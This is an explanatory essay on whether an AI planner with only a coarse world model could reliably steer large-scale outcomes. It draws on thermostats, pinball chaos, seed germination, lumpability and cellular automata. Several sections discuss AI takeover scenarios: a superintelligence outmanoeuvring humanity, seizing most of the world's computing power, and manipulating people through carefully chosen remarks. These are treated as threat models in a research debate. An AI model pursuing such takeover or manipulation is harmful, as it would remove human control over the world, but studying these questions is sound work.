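# Can an AI steer large-scale outcomes with only a coarse model of the world?

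## What does it mean to steer towards a large-scale outcome?

A planner steers towards a large-scale outcome when its actions make the world more likely to end up with some broad property, such as a warm house or a lower rate of inflation. The planner may be a person, an organisation or an AI system. Whether an AI system could steer a whole society in this way is disputed in the study of AI risk. Some critics argue that the world is too unpredictable for any machine, however capable, to do it reliably. A common reply is that a planner with a broad target does not need to predict small details. Both arguments depend heavily on what words such as "coarse", "target" and "reliable" mean, which can be illustrated with a heated bedroom.

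### The bedroom and its description

A bedroom of 50 cubic metres holds just over 10^27 molecules of air, based on the figure in the University of Central Florida's *Chapter 15 Thermodynamics* of about 2.7 × 10^19 atoms per cubic centimetre of gas at 0 °C and ordinary pressure. The room's *microstate* is a complete description of it at the finest level of detail under consideration. For a gas, that means the position and momentum of every molecule, or six numbers per molecule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023). Someone can warm the bedroom on a winter night without knowing its microstate.

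A *macrostate* is a set of microstates that share some large-scale property and are treated as one state. All the arrangements of molecules that would make a thermometer read 20 °C, to the nearest degree, form a single macrostate. Swapping two molecules changes the microstate but not the temperature. A *coarse-graining* is a rule that assigns each microstate to exactly one macrostate. In theory any subset of microstates could serve as a macrostate, as Altair notes in *Introduction to abstract entropy*, though people usually define one by something they can observe. One could sort the bedroom's microstates by separate temperatures at floor and ceiling, more coarsely by average temperature, or more coarsely still into "warm enough" and "too cold".

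The planner also needs a *world model*, which is whatever it uses to predict what follows from its actions. A world model is coarse if it tracks only macrostates. Here is one for the bedroom, with invented numbers. Each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature and the temperature outside, and the heater at full power adds 4 °C. If T is the indoor temperature, O the outdoor temperature and u the fraction of full power in use, then

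T (an hour later) = T − 0.1 × (T − O) + 4u

Three quantities replace the roughly 10^28 that would describe the individual molecules. This works only to the extent that the current temperatures and the heater setting determine the probabilities for the next temperature, whatever the individual molecules are doing. This property is called *closure*. *Abstraction leakage* occurs when the omitted detail changes the large-scale result.

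The *target region* is the set of outcomes that count as success for the planner, such as any bedroom temperature between 19 and 21 °C at seven in the morning. Suppose that at four the bedroom is at 12 °C and the air outside is at 2 °C. The model predicts 15 °C after one hour at full power, 17.7 °C after two and 20.1 °C after three, after which 45 per cent power should hold the room at about 20 °C. "Full power from four to seven, then 45 per cent" is an *open-loop plan*, a sequence of actions that the planner fixes in advance and carries out without looking at the results. Such a plan works only to the extent that the model matches reality, a weakness that Laurent Lessard's course notes on control engineering, *Introduction*, illustrate with a shower. If the outdoor temperature has dropped to −8 °C without the planner noticing, the bedroom reaches only 17.4 °C at seven and then cools towards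 10 °C.

A thermostat instead measures the temperature and adjusts the heater, so on the colder day the heater ends up running at about 70 per cent of full power even though nobody forecast the cold. *Closed-loop control*, or feedback, means choosing each action after observing the results of earlier ones. It can make up for some of the model's errors.

### Measuring the steering

To steer is to act so that the world ends in the target region more often than it otherwise would. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers a way to put a number on this. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, starts from a ranking of outcomes by how much the planner prefers them, together with a measure of how large any set of outcomes is. Take the outcome that actually came about and collect every outcome that ranks at least as high. Let p be the share of all the possibilities that this collection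 takes up. The optimisation power, in bits, is then

log₂(1/p)

Suppose the sleeper wants the room as near as possible to 20 °C, and it ends up at 20.5 °C. The outcomes at least as good are those between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. If the unheated bedroom would be in that range on one January morning in 1,024, then p is 1/1,024, and the result represents 10 bits because 2^10 = 1,024. Each additional bit halves p, so a probability of one in a million is about 20 bits. The calculation includes every outcome at least as good because any exact temperature, good or bad, is extremely improbable when specified to enough decimal places.

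The answer depends heavily on the baseline. The share p is meant to be the probability of doing this well without optimisation, so someone has to estimate what would have happened without it. In June, when an unheated bedroom might fall within the band every other morning, the same 20.5 °C represents one bit of steering. Two people who disagree about how the world behaves when left alone will also disagree about how much steering took place.

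A harder problem is that the number describes an outcome, and outcomes can be lucky. On that one warm January morning in 1,024, an empty house with no heater scores 10 bits. Yudkowsky sketches a variant for rating plans. If we know what a plan leads to, or can measure its results repeatedly, we can ask how improbably good its expected results are among those of all possible plans. A commenter on the post argued that if any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against the presence of an optimiser, however unlikely it was to happen by chance. Later attempts have not produced an agreed replacement. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) reports evidence against the hope of a mathematical theory of optimisation modelled on information theory. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines another quantity and gives algorithms for computing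 it.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) replaces Yudkowsky's criterion of improbability with robustness. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, the *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. The system includes both what acts and what is acted on, so here it consists of the bedroom, heater and thermostat together. The temperature returns to 20 °C whether the room starts at 5 °C or 15 °C, even if someone opens the window for ten minutes.

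Every basin has an edge. At full power this heater can keep the bedroom at most 40 °C warmer than the air outside, so the system can't reach its target when the outdoor temperature falls below −20 °C. A system can also be robust to some disturbances and fragile to others. The bedroom recovers from an open window, but not from a cut thermostat wire.

Requiring recovery rules out some things that look like steering. The researcher Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimiser, since it confines water molecules to a small region. Flint excludes it because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. Insulation in the bedroom fails for the same reason, since it slows the cooling of a room that is already at 20 °C but does nothing to warm one at 12 °C. Rolling billiard balls also fail, because if you move one, they come to rest in a different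 pattern.

Flint's account seems the more useful of the two for a planner in an unpredictable world, since such a planner has to reach its target from many starting points and despite many accidents. But a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies as an optimising system under this definition, even though no planner is involved, and the definition doesn't measure how hard the target was to reach.

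Both accounts allow for an observer who can predict the outcome but not the route to it. Someone who opens and shuts the bedroom window at random cannot say when the heater will switch on, but can say with some confidence what the temperature will be at seven. Yudkowsky treats this as the mark of a case where talking about optimisation is useful. But this is an observer's forecast about a planner already known to work, so it does not show that the planner itself could manage without good predictions.

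Steering takes many starting points to few end points, which is puzzling because the laws of physics are reversible at the finest level, so two different microstates never evolve into the same one. Daniel C, writing on optimisation and thermodynamics, concludes that convergence can happen only in a part of the world, and that the disorder removed from that part has to go somewhere else, for instance into the surroundings as waste heat. Yudkowsky had similarly observed that people can optimise because they care about only a few variables, which leaves them somewhere to put the disorder. A sleeper who cared about the position of every molecule inside and outside the house would have nowhere to put it. To that extent, some indifference to detail is necessary for steering, as well as saving the planner some calculation.

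### A coarse target is not always a likely one

A target that contains an astronomical number of microstates can still be hard to hit. If a box holds ten molecules, and each can be in the left half or the right, there are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely arrangements. Morningside University's *Entropy and a box of air* shows that 252 of them have five molecules on each side and 10 have nine on the left. Only one has all ten on the left, so "everything on the left" is another 10-bit outcome.

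With 1,000 molecules, about 10^140 arrangements put exactly 900 on the left. An even split has about 10^299 arrangements, which makes it about 10^159 times as likely. Finding at least 900 molecules on the left would be an outcome of roughly 535 bits, even though the target contains far too many arrangements for anyone to list. Lecture notes from Jamia Physics show that the chance of all N particles of a gas being in one particular half of their container is 1/2^N. For the bedroom, that outcome would be more than 10^27 bits.

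The coarseness of a target doesn't determine whether a planner can reach it. For example, these three descriptions of the bedroom are about equally coarse, since each ignores nearly all the detail and contains an immense number of microstates. "The air fills the room evenly" comes true without a planner. "The room is at 20 °C on a January morning" requires a heater. "All the air is in the left half" is beyond any heater or thermostat, and waiting for it to happen by chance is hopeless. The descriptions differ in the share of the possibilities they take up under the baseline, and in what the planner has available to change the odds.

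### Reaching, staying and reliability

A heater stuck at full power, with the air outside at 2 °C, warms the bedroom through 20 °C on the way to 42 °C, so the room enters the target region but leaves it within the hour. Lessard's bather, who waits too long before turning down the hot water, overshoots in the same way. In an extreme case from physics, a gas in a sealed box must return arbitrarily close to its initial state infinitely many times, by a theorem of Henri Poincaré that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A gas that began in the left half of its box will therefore eventually return there for a moment, even though nobody steered it.

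Staying in a target region is usually harder than reaching it. Suppose a heater has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping a bedroom between 19 and 21 °C through any given hour, and failures in different hours are independent. The chance that the room stays in that range throughout a 90-day winter, or 2,160 hours, is about 12 per cent. Whether this matters depends on whether the system can recover. Control engineers often settle for stability, which FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a textbook on feedback, describes as bounded disturbances giving bounded errors. A bedroom that drops to 18 °C and recovers has not failed by that standard. For some targets, though, a single departure is permanent. A claim about staying in the region also needs a time limit, since every heater eventually breaks down. Flint suggests defining an optimising system by its tendency up to some time T.

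Under the definition given earlier, any increase in the chance of success counts as steering. A planner that raises the chance from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 10 makes success about a hundred times more likely but still fails nine times out of ten. *Reliable* steering requires a high probability of success over the range of circumstances that the planner is likely to meet. How high depends on how bad a failure would be. A sleeper can put up with one cold morning in ten, but a planner with a single attempt and a great deal to lose may not accept a one-in-ten chance of failure. A one-in-ten chance of success is far from reliable, but if success would be a disaster for other people, they may still find that chance too high. An argument that reliable steering is impossible would not remove that worry.

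## Why might unpredictability limit an AI, and what is the reply?

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. Few people in the dispute about AI think a machine could know this much. The dispute is about how much less a planner can achieve when it knows less.

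Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that unpredictability would considerably limit even a *superintelligence*, which they define as a system with as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as one likes, but still subject to the laws of physics. They grant that such a system could far outperform people at many tasks, though not at tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly. They argue that other tasks are too hard for anyone to do well, however intelligent. Their main example is predicting the distant future of a chaotic system.

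The idea is older than their essay, and Sotala's 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* traces it to 2010. In the 2010 version, an unpredictable environment presents so many possibilities that a planner needs exponentially more resources to look a little further ahead, so extra intelligence soon stops helping.

### Twelve bounces

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially with time. Suppose that a forecaster begins with an error ε, that the error multiplies by g at every step, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error exceeds Δ. After n steps the error is ε × gⁿ, so the forecast lasts for

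n = log(Δ/ε) / log(g)

steps. Better instruments make ε smaller, but ε appears only inside a logarithm. Each tenfold improvement in measurement buys the same few extra steps as the one before. Weather is the classic case. Simulations of the atmosphere do well for a few days, according to Heninger and Johnson, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from the historical record for the same place.

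AI Impacts, the research group that published the essay, worked through a simpler case, an idealised game of pinball. Three discs stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and a ball bounces off them without losing speed. The player launches the ball and wants it to stay among the discs for as long as possible.

Let R be the radius of each disc and L the gap between them. Now compare two launches along parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. The balls strike a curved surface at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by at least d/R radians. A ball leaves a disc at the same angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference, so the two paths diverge at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least

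d × 2L/R

apart. With discs 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart, the error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. The calculation assumes that both balls start with exactly the same velocity. Any error there would make things worse.

If the player can place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the next disc in the centre may miss it altogether. Quantum mechanics rules out a much better launch, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. A player who can aim only to within a tenth of a millimetre can't predict the ball's path after four bounces, so aiming a million times more precisely makes the forecast only three times as long. AI Impacts concludes that a player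 who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently, however intelligent the player is.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to people. Neurons and networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and small differences between them typically grow large in less than a second. In whatever respects a brain is chaotic, even a perfect copy would soon behave differently from the original. An AI could not then work out what to say to someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of them. AI Impacts also discusses a type of story sometimes told about superintelligence, in which an isolated AI makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, and this starts a chain of events, too complex for any human to follow, that ends in factories that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous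 because the chain would pass through something chaotic at several points, but admits that few people's worries about AI depend on such a story.

### Strategy over years

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a related argument that does not need a strict definition of chaos. They argued that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb and a brilliant forecaster has no advantage over a competent one. Extra ability helps only with questions that fall between those a rule of thumb can settle and those too unpredictable for anyone to forecast well. Barak and Edelman put engineering, medicine and law in this middle range, and think that running a company or a country lies largely beyond it.

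Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other consisting entirely of AI systems. The AI chief executive could follow a strategy too intricate for anyone to explain, as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that depend on a huge number of possible replies. They doubt that this would help much, because a plan with so many branches relies on predictions that can't be made reliably in real life. They accept that someone might build an AI that makes and carries out long-term plans. But they argue that anyone worried about losing control to such a system should ask how it would fare against people with powerful AI tools of their own, and they expect its advantage to be modest.

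The evidence comes from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. The table below gives average scores for men in various occupations, taken from research by Dal Bó and colleagues. The last column shows roughly how many standard deviations each score is above the general average.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
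| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than politicians and chief executives, although the heads of the largest firms earn about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average, but leaders do not score that high.

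The table only weakly supports this conclusion. AI Impacts points out that leaders may need some other quality, such as charisma. If organisations have to trade intelligence against charisma when they choose a leader, the table would show the same scores even if intelligence were very useful in the job. AI Impacts also objects that a problem isn't easy to master just because it has a long horizon. Working out which rules of thumb to trust in an unpredictable setting can be very difficult. Each further bit of intelligence helps less as chaos increases, but doing as well as possible may still take great skill.

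The figures for chief executives also fit the theory poorly. Their scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7, even though the heads of larger firms make decisions that affect more people and probably reach further ahead. Those at the largest firms score only a tenth of a point below lawyers. All these averages lie within one standard deviation of each other, so they are a poor guide to a system far outside the human range. AI Impacts, though sympathetic to the general idea, thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. In its view, people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

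In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Their prediction is more specific than a general appeal to chaos and, unlike that appeal, can be tested against forecasting records.

### Playing the ball instead of predicting it

Some people are much better at pinball than others, which would be surprising if nobody could plan a good strategy. AI Impacts explains that professional players score mostly from the parts of the table where the ball's path is predictable. They catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back to the flippers. AI Impacts takes this as further evidence that chaos limits skill, because even experts have to avoid it.

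Critics of the pinball argument reply that the limit on prediction is real but does not limit a player's score, and they seem to be right. The calculation describes a ball that nobody touches after the launch. A real player catches the ball repeatedly, and each catch wipes out the error that has built up. Someone who can do this reliably can keep scoring for a very long time without being able to predict 12 bounces ahead. Experts would play the same way if the calculated limit were 5 bounces or 500. How far this kind of correction can make up for poor prediction in general depends on feedback.

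A planner also has some choice over what it needs to predict. Suppose one action leads to a situation so chaotic that nobody can foresee even the next moment, while another leads reliably to the best available result. The planner should take the second, and it doesn't need to know what would have followed from the first. An AI asked for a plan could likewise discard plans that depend on unpredictable events and look for one that doesn't. The story about the tone of voice describes a bad plan because it depends on such events, and a capable planner would quickly notice this.

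The rules of a game make the planner's options look narrower than they are. The idealised player may only launch the ball, but someone who cared only about the score could add more flippers, drag the ball with a magnet or tamper with the scoreboard. Chaos among the discs would not prevent any of these.

But a planner can choose a dependable route only if one exists. The table has a ramp because its designer put one there, but nobody designed the world to provide a dependable route to every goal. Intelligence also can't make up for every shortage. A perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones, and an AI with too little information or too few means of acting could likewise fail however well it reasoned. The usual reply is that an AI competing with people only needs to do better than they do, not reach the limits set by physics. That is fair, but it shifts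 the argument from predictability to who starts with more information and means of acting.

### Few variables and many revisions

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that people are near them. How predictable something is depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasters, for example, relied largely on guesswork until meteorological theory gave them dependable signs to look for.

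He also doubts that better forecasts always require a vastly larger model. One of his examples, from the psychologist Gary Klein, is a professor who forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. The professor's model had three causal factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) and a few steps from one stage to the next. It was right in many respects. Less expert forecasters could name only inflation and unemployment, and relied mostly on their political leanings.

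The professor's one notable mistake was to expect Poland's government to close unproductive plants as readily as it had promised. Sotala thinks that adding the government's caution as a fourth variable might have improved the next forecast considerably. This is encouraging for a planner with a coarse model, because the fix didn't require modelling 38 million Poles individually. But the professor learned about the missing variable only after it had caused an error, and we can't tell from a single success how often three variables are enough.

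Sotala's conclusion is more modest than the pictures of superintelligence that the critics attack. He agrees that no AI could make a single plan for world conquest that allowed for every possibility. An expert at most games can't plan a winning sequence from the first move either, but still beats a novice by responding better as the game develops. An AI might outdo its human adversaries in the same way, by learning from new situations and reacting to them faster. He leaves open what would happen if those adversaries had AI systems to detect it and respond, the situation Barak and Edelman consider decisive.

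Another common reply is that the objection *proves too much*, because it would also rule out things that we know happen. Achieving a goal requires planning, planning requires prediction, and the world is full of chaotic systems, so by the same reasoning people should not be able to achieve very much. Yet people have travelled to the moon and survived in Antarctica. To argue that unpredictability limits an AI without limiting people, the critic must also claim that people have already found nearly all the useful predictable structure. This is hard to show, especially for anyone who expects science to keep progressing.

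The reply is a good answer to the claim that chaos makes effective planning impossible. It is a much weaker answer to Barak and Edelman, who never denied that people can plan. They claim that additional intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains as the planning horizon lengthens, which is compatible with what humans have achieved.

### The melting ice cube

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), distinguish between easy and hard calls about the future. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. They think the outcome of a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence is also an easy call, though the moves leading to it are not.

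The ice cube example shows that a macrostate can be predictable when the microstate is not, so "nobody can predict the result" does not follow directly from "nobody can predict the details". In pinball, too, a ball bouncing among three discs will almost certainly have escaped after a hundred bounces, though nobody can predict which gap it will leave through.

However, being able to predict an outcome doesn't mean being able to bring one about. An observer can predict that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, knowing only that ice melts in hot water, because melting happens without anyone planning it. Someone who wants the glass to contain an ice cube in an hour needs a freezer and some idea of what happens to water inside one.

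The forecast about a conflict with a superintelligence, unlike the one about the ice, depends on the assumption that a planner can steer the outcome. The forecast that a heated bedroom will be warm at seven depends on the same kind of assumption. The critics dispute whether a superintelligence could steer the world, so the forecast about a conflict can't settle the matter for them.

### The reply as an argument

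The reply in its general form, which we can call the *macrostate reply*, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The planner's target is a set of macrostates. "The planner controls most of the world's computing power", for instance, is true of countless different arrangements of people, buildings and machines.
2. Whether the planner succeeds depends only on coarse variables, in this case how much computing power there is and who controls it.
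3. A coarse model can predict those variables, and can predict how the planner's actions will influence them, well enough for the planner to succeed.
4. Therefore the planner does not need to predict microstates.

Step 1 describes what the planner wants. Step 2 follows from it, because if the target is defined by coarse variables, finer details of the final state can't change whether the planner has succeeded. Step 3 is a different kind of claim because it concerns everything that happens before success is checked. During that time, a detail that will not matter in itself at the end can still determine which macrostate the world reaches.

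The pinball table is a counterexample. Suppose the target is for the ball to leave the three discs by the left-hand gap. This target is coarse, and success depends on one coarse variable with only three values, so steps 1 and 2 are true. But if the ball will bounce 15 times before it leaves, differences smaller than an atom at the start decide which gap it takes, and a model that tracks only coarse variables can do little better than guess. Step 3 is false in this case, so it doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2.

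A player who has not yet launched the ball can, with only ordinary aim, bounce it once off the nearest disc and out through the left-hand gap. The table and the target are the same as before, but step 3 is now true. Let P(G | m, a) be the probability of ending in the target region G if the present macrostate is m and the planner takes action a. A planner with a coarse model can steer deliberately if some available action makes this probability higher than it would otherwise be, and if the planner can use the model to identify that action. Both conditions depend on how the world gets from m to G and on what the planner can do along the way.

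History may contain cases like the 15-bounce ball. Sotala mentions the idea that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The sex of an embryo depends on which sperm reaches the egg. "Germany is a dictatorship at war with its neighbours" is a very coarse description of a country, yet a microscopic accident half a century earlier may have helped make it true. Nobody can say what would have happened otherwise, so the example suggests that such details can matter but doesn't establish how often they do.

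Step 3 can also fail without the planner having to predict microstates. In the Polish case, a three-variable model left out something important, and a fourth variable might have supplied it. A model can include many more variables than that without describing every atom. But when the trouble is chaos, more detail helps little, because no planner can measure it finely enough. The critics can then accept that nobody needs to predict microstates where a coarse model works, and add that where chaos makes it fail, nobody can hit the target by prediction at all.

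Heninger and Johnson concede part of step 3. They note that in relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion can be predictable even when the motion itself is not, so a coarse-grained model can avoid the uncertainty in the details. The exceptions they describe are systems whose statistics also change unpredictably and systems whose long-run pattern depends on exactly how they started. A coarse model of such a system may fail along with the detailed one. The dispute is therefore about whether economies, governments and wars behave more like the simple systems or more like the exceptions, and Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that proofs are hard to find for systems this messy.

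The critics mostly argue that long-range predictions fail in general. But a planner that can choose its own route needs only one that is predictable enough, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay. Showing that no such route exists would take a much stronger argument. Still, until somebody describes such a route, it is only a possibility, and people who want to block it may be able to predict it too.

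Barak and Edelman could accept the macrostate reply. If a few coarse variables are enough to plan with, people can plan with them too, and an AI gains little from its finer predictions. To overpower its opponents, the AI would then need some other advantage, such as the reaction speed that Sotala describes.

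## Does a coarse target mean that a coarse model can predict it?

"The bedroom is warm at seven" and "the ball leaves by the left-hand gap" are both coarse targets. A coarse model can predict the bedroom's warmth, but it can't predict which gap the ball leaves by once the ball has bounced a dozen times, because only the bedroom model has closure.

### When detail makes no difference

Suppose a system changes step by step, and p(i, j) is the probability that it goes from microstate i to microstate j. Now sort the microstates into macrostates. From microstate i, the chance of landing anywhere in a macrostate N is the sum of p(i, j) over every j in N. The coarse-graining is *lumpable*, a term associated with the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, if all the microstates in a macrostate agree about these chances:

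Σ p(i, j) = Σ p(i′, j), summing over all j in N

for every macrostate N and every pair i and i′ that share a macrostate. For a planner, this has to hold for each action it might take.

Suppose that, at each step, one molecule in the box of ten is chosen at random and moves to the other half. If nine are on the left, there are ten possible microstates, depending on which molecule is alone on the right. In all ten, the number on the left falls to eight with probability 9/10 and rises to ten with probability 1/10. For every other count, too, the probabilities depend only on the count, so a model with eleven macrostates, one for each count from zero to ten, predicts the count exactly as well as a model with all 1,024 microstates.

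Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, analyse a general version of this box. They call a large-scale process informationally closed if knowing the microstates would not improve predictions of it. They compare such a process to software, where the result of the command c = a + b depends on a and b but not on the spin of the electrons in the computer's transistors. They prove that informationally closed processes exist only where a version of lumpability holds.

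Some models of people meet the condition too. Rosas and colleagues discuss one in which refugees move between camps. Under certain assumptions, the current number of people in each camp determines the probabilities for the numbers at the next step, so a forecaster can ignore who is where. In the model, a person's chance of leaving depends on the camp. If families with relatives elsewhere left sooner than others, how fast a camp emptied could also depend on which families were in it, and the head count would no longer be enough.

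### A tray of seeds

Suppose a gardener sows 1,000 seeds that look alike and wants them to germinate within ten days. Half are slow (microstate a) and have a 0.1 chance of germinating each day. The other half are fast (microstate b) and have a 0.5 chance. A seed that doesn't germinate stays slow or fast, as it was before. The gardener's model has only two macrostates, "not yet germinated" and "germinated", and gives every seed that hasn't germinated the average daily chance of 0.3.

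The model is right about the first day, when about 300 seeds germinate. But 250 of those are fast and only 50 are slow, which leaves 250 fast seeds and 450 slow ones. On the second day about 170 germinate, while the model predicts 210. By the tenth day almost every remaining seed is slow, and the daily rate has dropped to about 10 per cent. The chances of success within ten days are:

- according to the coarse model, 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent
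- in reality, 1 − ½(0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰), or about 83 per cent

The gardener expects 28 failures but gets about 175, because the coarse model leaves out whether each seed is fast or slow. This kind of error is called abstraction leakage.

Suppose the gardener first heats the greenhouse, and the heat turns every fast seed into a slow one. The success rate falls to 65 per cent, although nothing the model tracks has changed. There are still 1,000 ungerminated seeds. A gardener who had watched a hundred unheated trays might have dropped the model and written down "83 per cent in ten days", but that figure would be wrong here too, because it applies only to an equal mix of fast and slow seeds. Rosas and colleagues similarly warn about their own results that, unless the microscopic description includes everything relevant, a process that seems closed when left alone may not stay closed when someone intervenes.

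The leak would nearly disappear if, every night, each remaining seed became fast or slow with equal probability. For a tray that starts with an equal mix, 0.3 would then be the right figure every day and 97 per cent would be the right forecast. Mathematicians call this *weak* lumpability because it depends on the starting mix, whereas *strong* lumpability holds for any mix. If the gardener heated this tray on the first morning, the first day's forecast would be wrong but the later ones would be right, and the ten-day success rate would fall only to 96 per cent. Fast mixing of this kind is one reason coarse models of gases work so well.

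How much the leak matters depends on the decision. A gardener who needs only half the seeds to germinate can act on any of the three figures. But a gardener who could instead buy seeds with a known success rate of 90 per cent would make the wrong choice by trusting the coarse model.

### Finding the missing variable

The gardener could fix the model by splitting "not yet germinated" into "fast" and "slow". This version is lumpable, and it still ignores everything else about the seeds.

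Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* turns this kind of repair into a general method. You start with the variables that you can observe and care about. If their history helps to predict their future even when you know their present values, you add a variable and test again. You stop when the present values alone predict as well as the whole history. Shalizi and Moore show that there is a single coarsest description at which this process can stop. Once people have chosen the starting variables, the system determines which others they need.

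One of their examples is a magnet. How a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has been in before, so the present field alone is not enough to forecast the response. Adding a single number, how magnetised the iron is now, works as well as keeping a record of all the earlier fields.

Other materials, such as the disordered magnets known as *spin glasses*, are harder to predict. They can respond differently to oscillating fields across sixteen orders of magnitude in frequency. To predict a spin glass's behavior, a physicist needs the probability of finding it in each of a great many semi-stable arrangements. Shalizi and Moore add that the missing variable may be impossible to measure.

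This weakens the step from a coarse target to a coarse model. The target determines which variables the planner starts with, but not how many more it will need. Shalizi and Moore also point out that coarsening a closed description usually doesn't produce another closed one, so a planner can't assume that its coarse description is closed. Finding the missing variable isn't always practical either, because it takes a lot of data. The gardener can get more data by sowing another tray, but nobody can rerun a country's history to find out what the model left out.

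Even a closed description may predict very little. If you put every microstate into one macrostate, you can be certain that the system will still be in it tomorrow, but that forecast is worthless. A series of fair coin tosses is also closed, because knowing past tosses can't raise the accuracy of a forecast above 50 per cent. The time between observations also matters. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, the energy still fluctuates slightly. Shalizi and Moore calculate that 87 per cent of the information in the energy's present value is relevant to its value a millisecond later. For the microstate, the figure is only 50 per cent even over a nanosecond, a millionth of that time. Yet if you measured the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, one reading would be no use in predicting the next.

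### How often do coarse descriptions exist?

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), looked for coarse descriptions of 256 simple artificial worlds called *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of black and white cells that all update at once. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some quickly settle down, while others produce patterns that look random. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for predicting its distant future.

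Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of N and gave each block a single state. They then looked for a new rule that would predict the blocks. For a description to count, two procedures had to give the same result from every possible start:

- run the original world for N steps, then convert the cells into blocks
- convert the cells into blocks first, then run the new rule for one step

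They found such descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them that swap left with right or black with white.

The detail they had to give up varied a great deal. In rule 184, a simple model of traffic, a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. The coarse model groups the cells into blocks of two and records only whether each block contains no cars, one or two. It predicts where the jams and empty stretches will be without tracking which half of a block a single car is in.

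Grouping cells loses more detail with rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which black stretches steadily shrink from their edges. Changing the cells inside a white block can alter an ever-growing area of the original pattern, but the coarse forecast stays the same and correct as long as the block still counts as white.

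For rule 110, the coarse description that is easy to predict leaves out almost everything of interest. The pattern white-black-white-black-white can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. If you colour a block of five cells black when it has that pattern and white otherwise, you can correctly predict that every block will be white after one step. Rule 110 can run any computer program, but this prediction doesn't help you work out what the program will do. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found descriptions of rule 110 that keep all of its long-run behaviour, but these merge only some of the possible blocks and don't make it simple to predict.

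A later paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), gives numerical evidence, though no proof, that nearly all cellular automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale. Some of these descriptions are as trivial as the one for rule 110. The trend was similar when Israeli and Goldenfeld required the two coarse states to cover equal numbers of blocks, which makes trivial descriptions harder to find.

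These results show that a system can be very complicated in detail and still have a simple large-scale description. They are weaker evidence that a planner will find one for its own target. Israeli and Goldenfeld could search for any description that worked, whereas a planner needs one that includes the outcome it wants. Cellular automata also apply one simple rule everywhere, unlike economies and governments. On the other hand, Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted only exact descriptions, and a planner can often manage with an approximate one.

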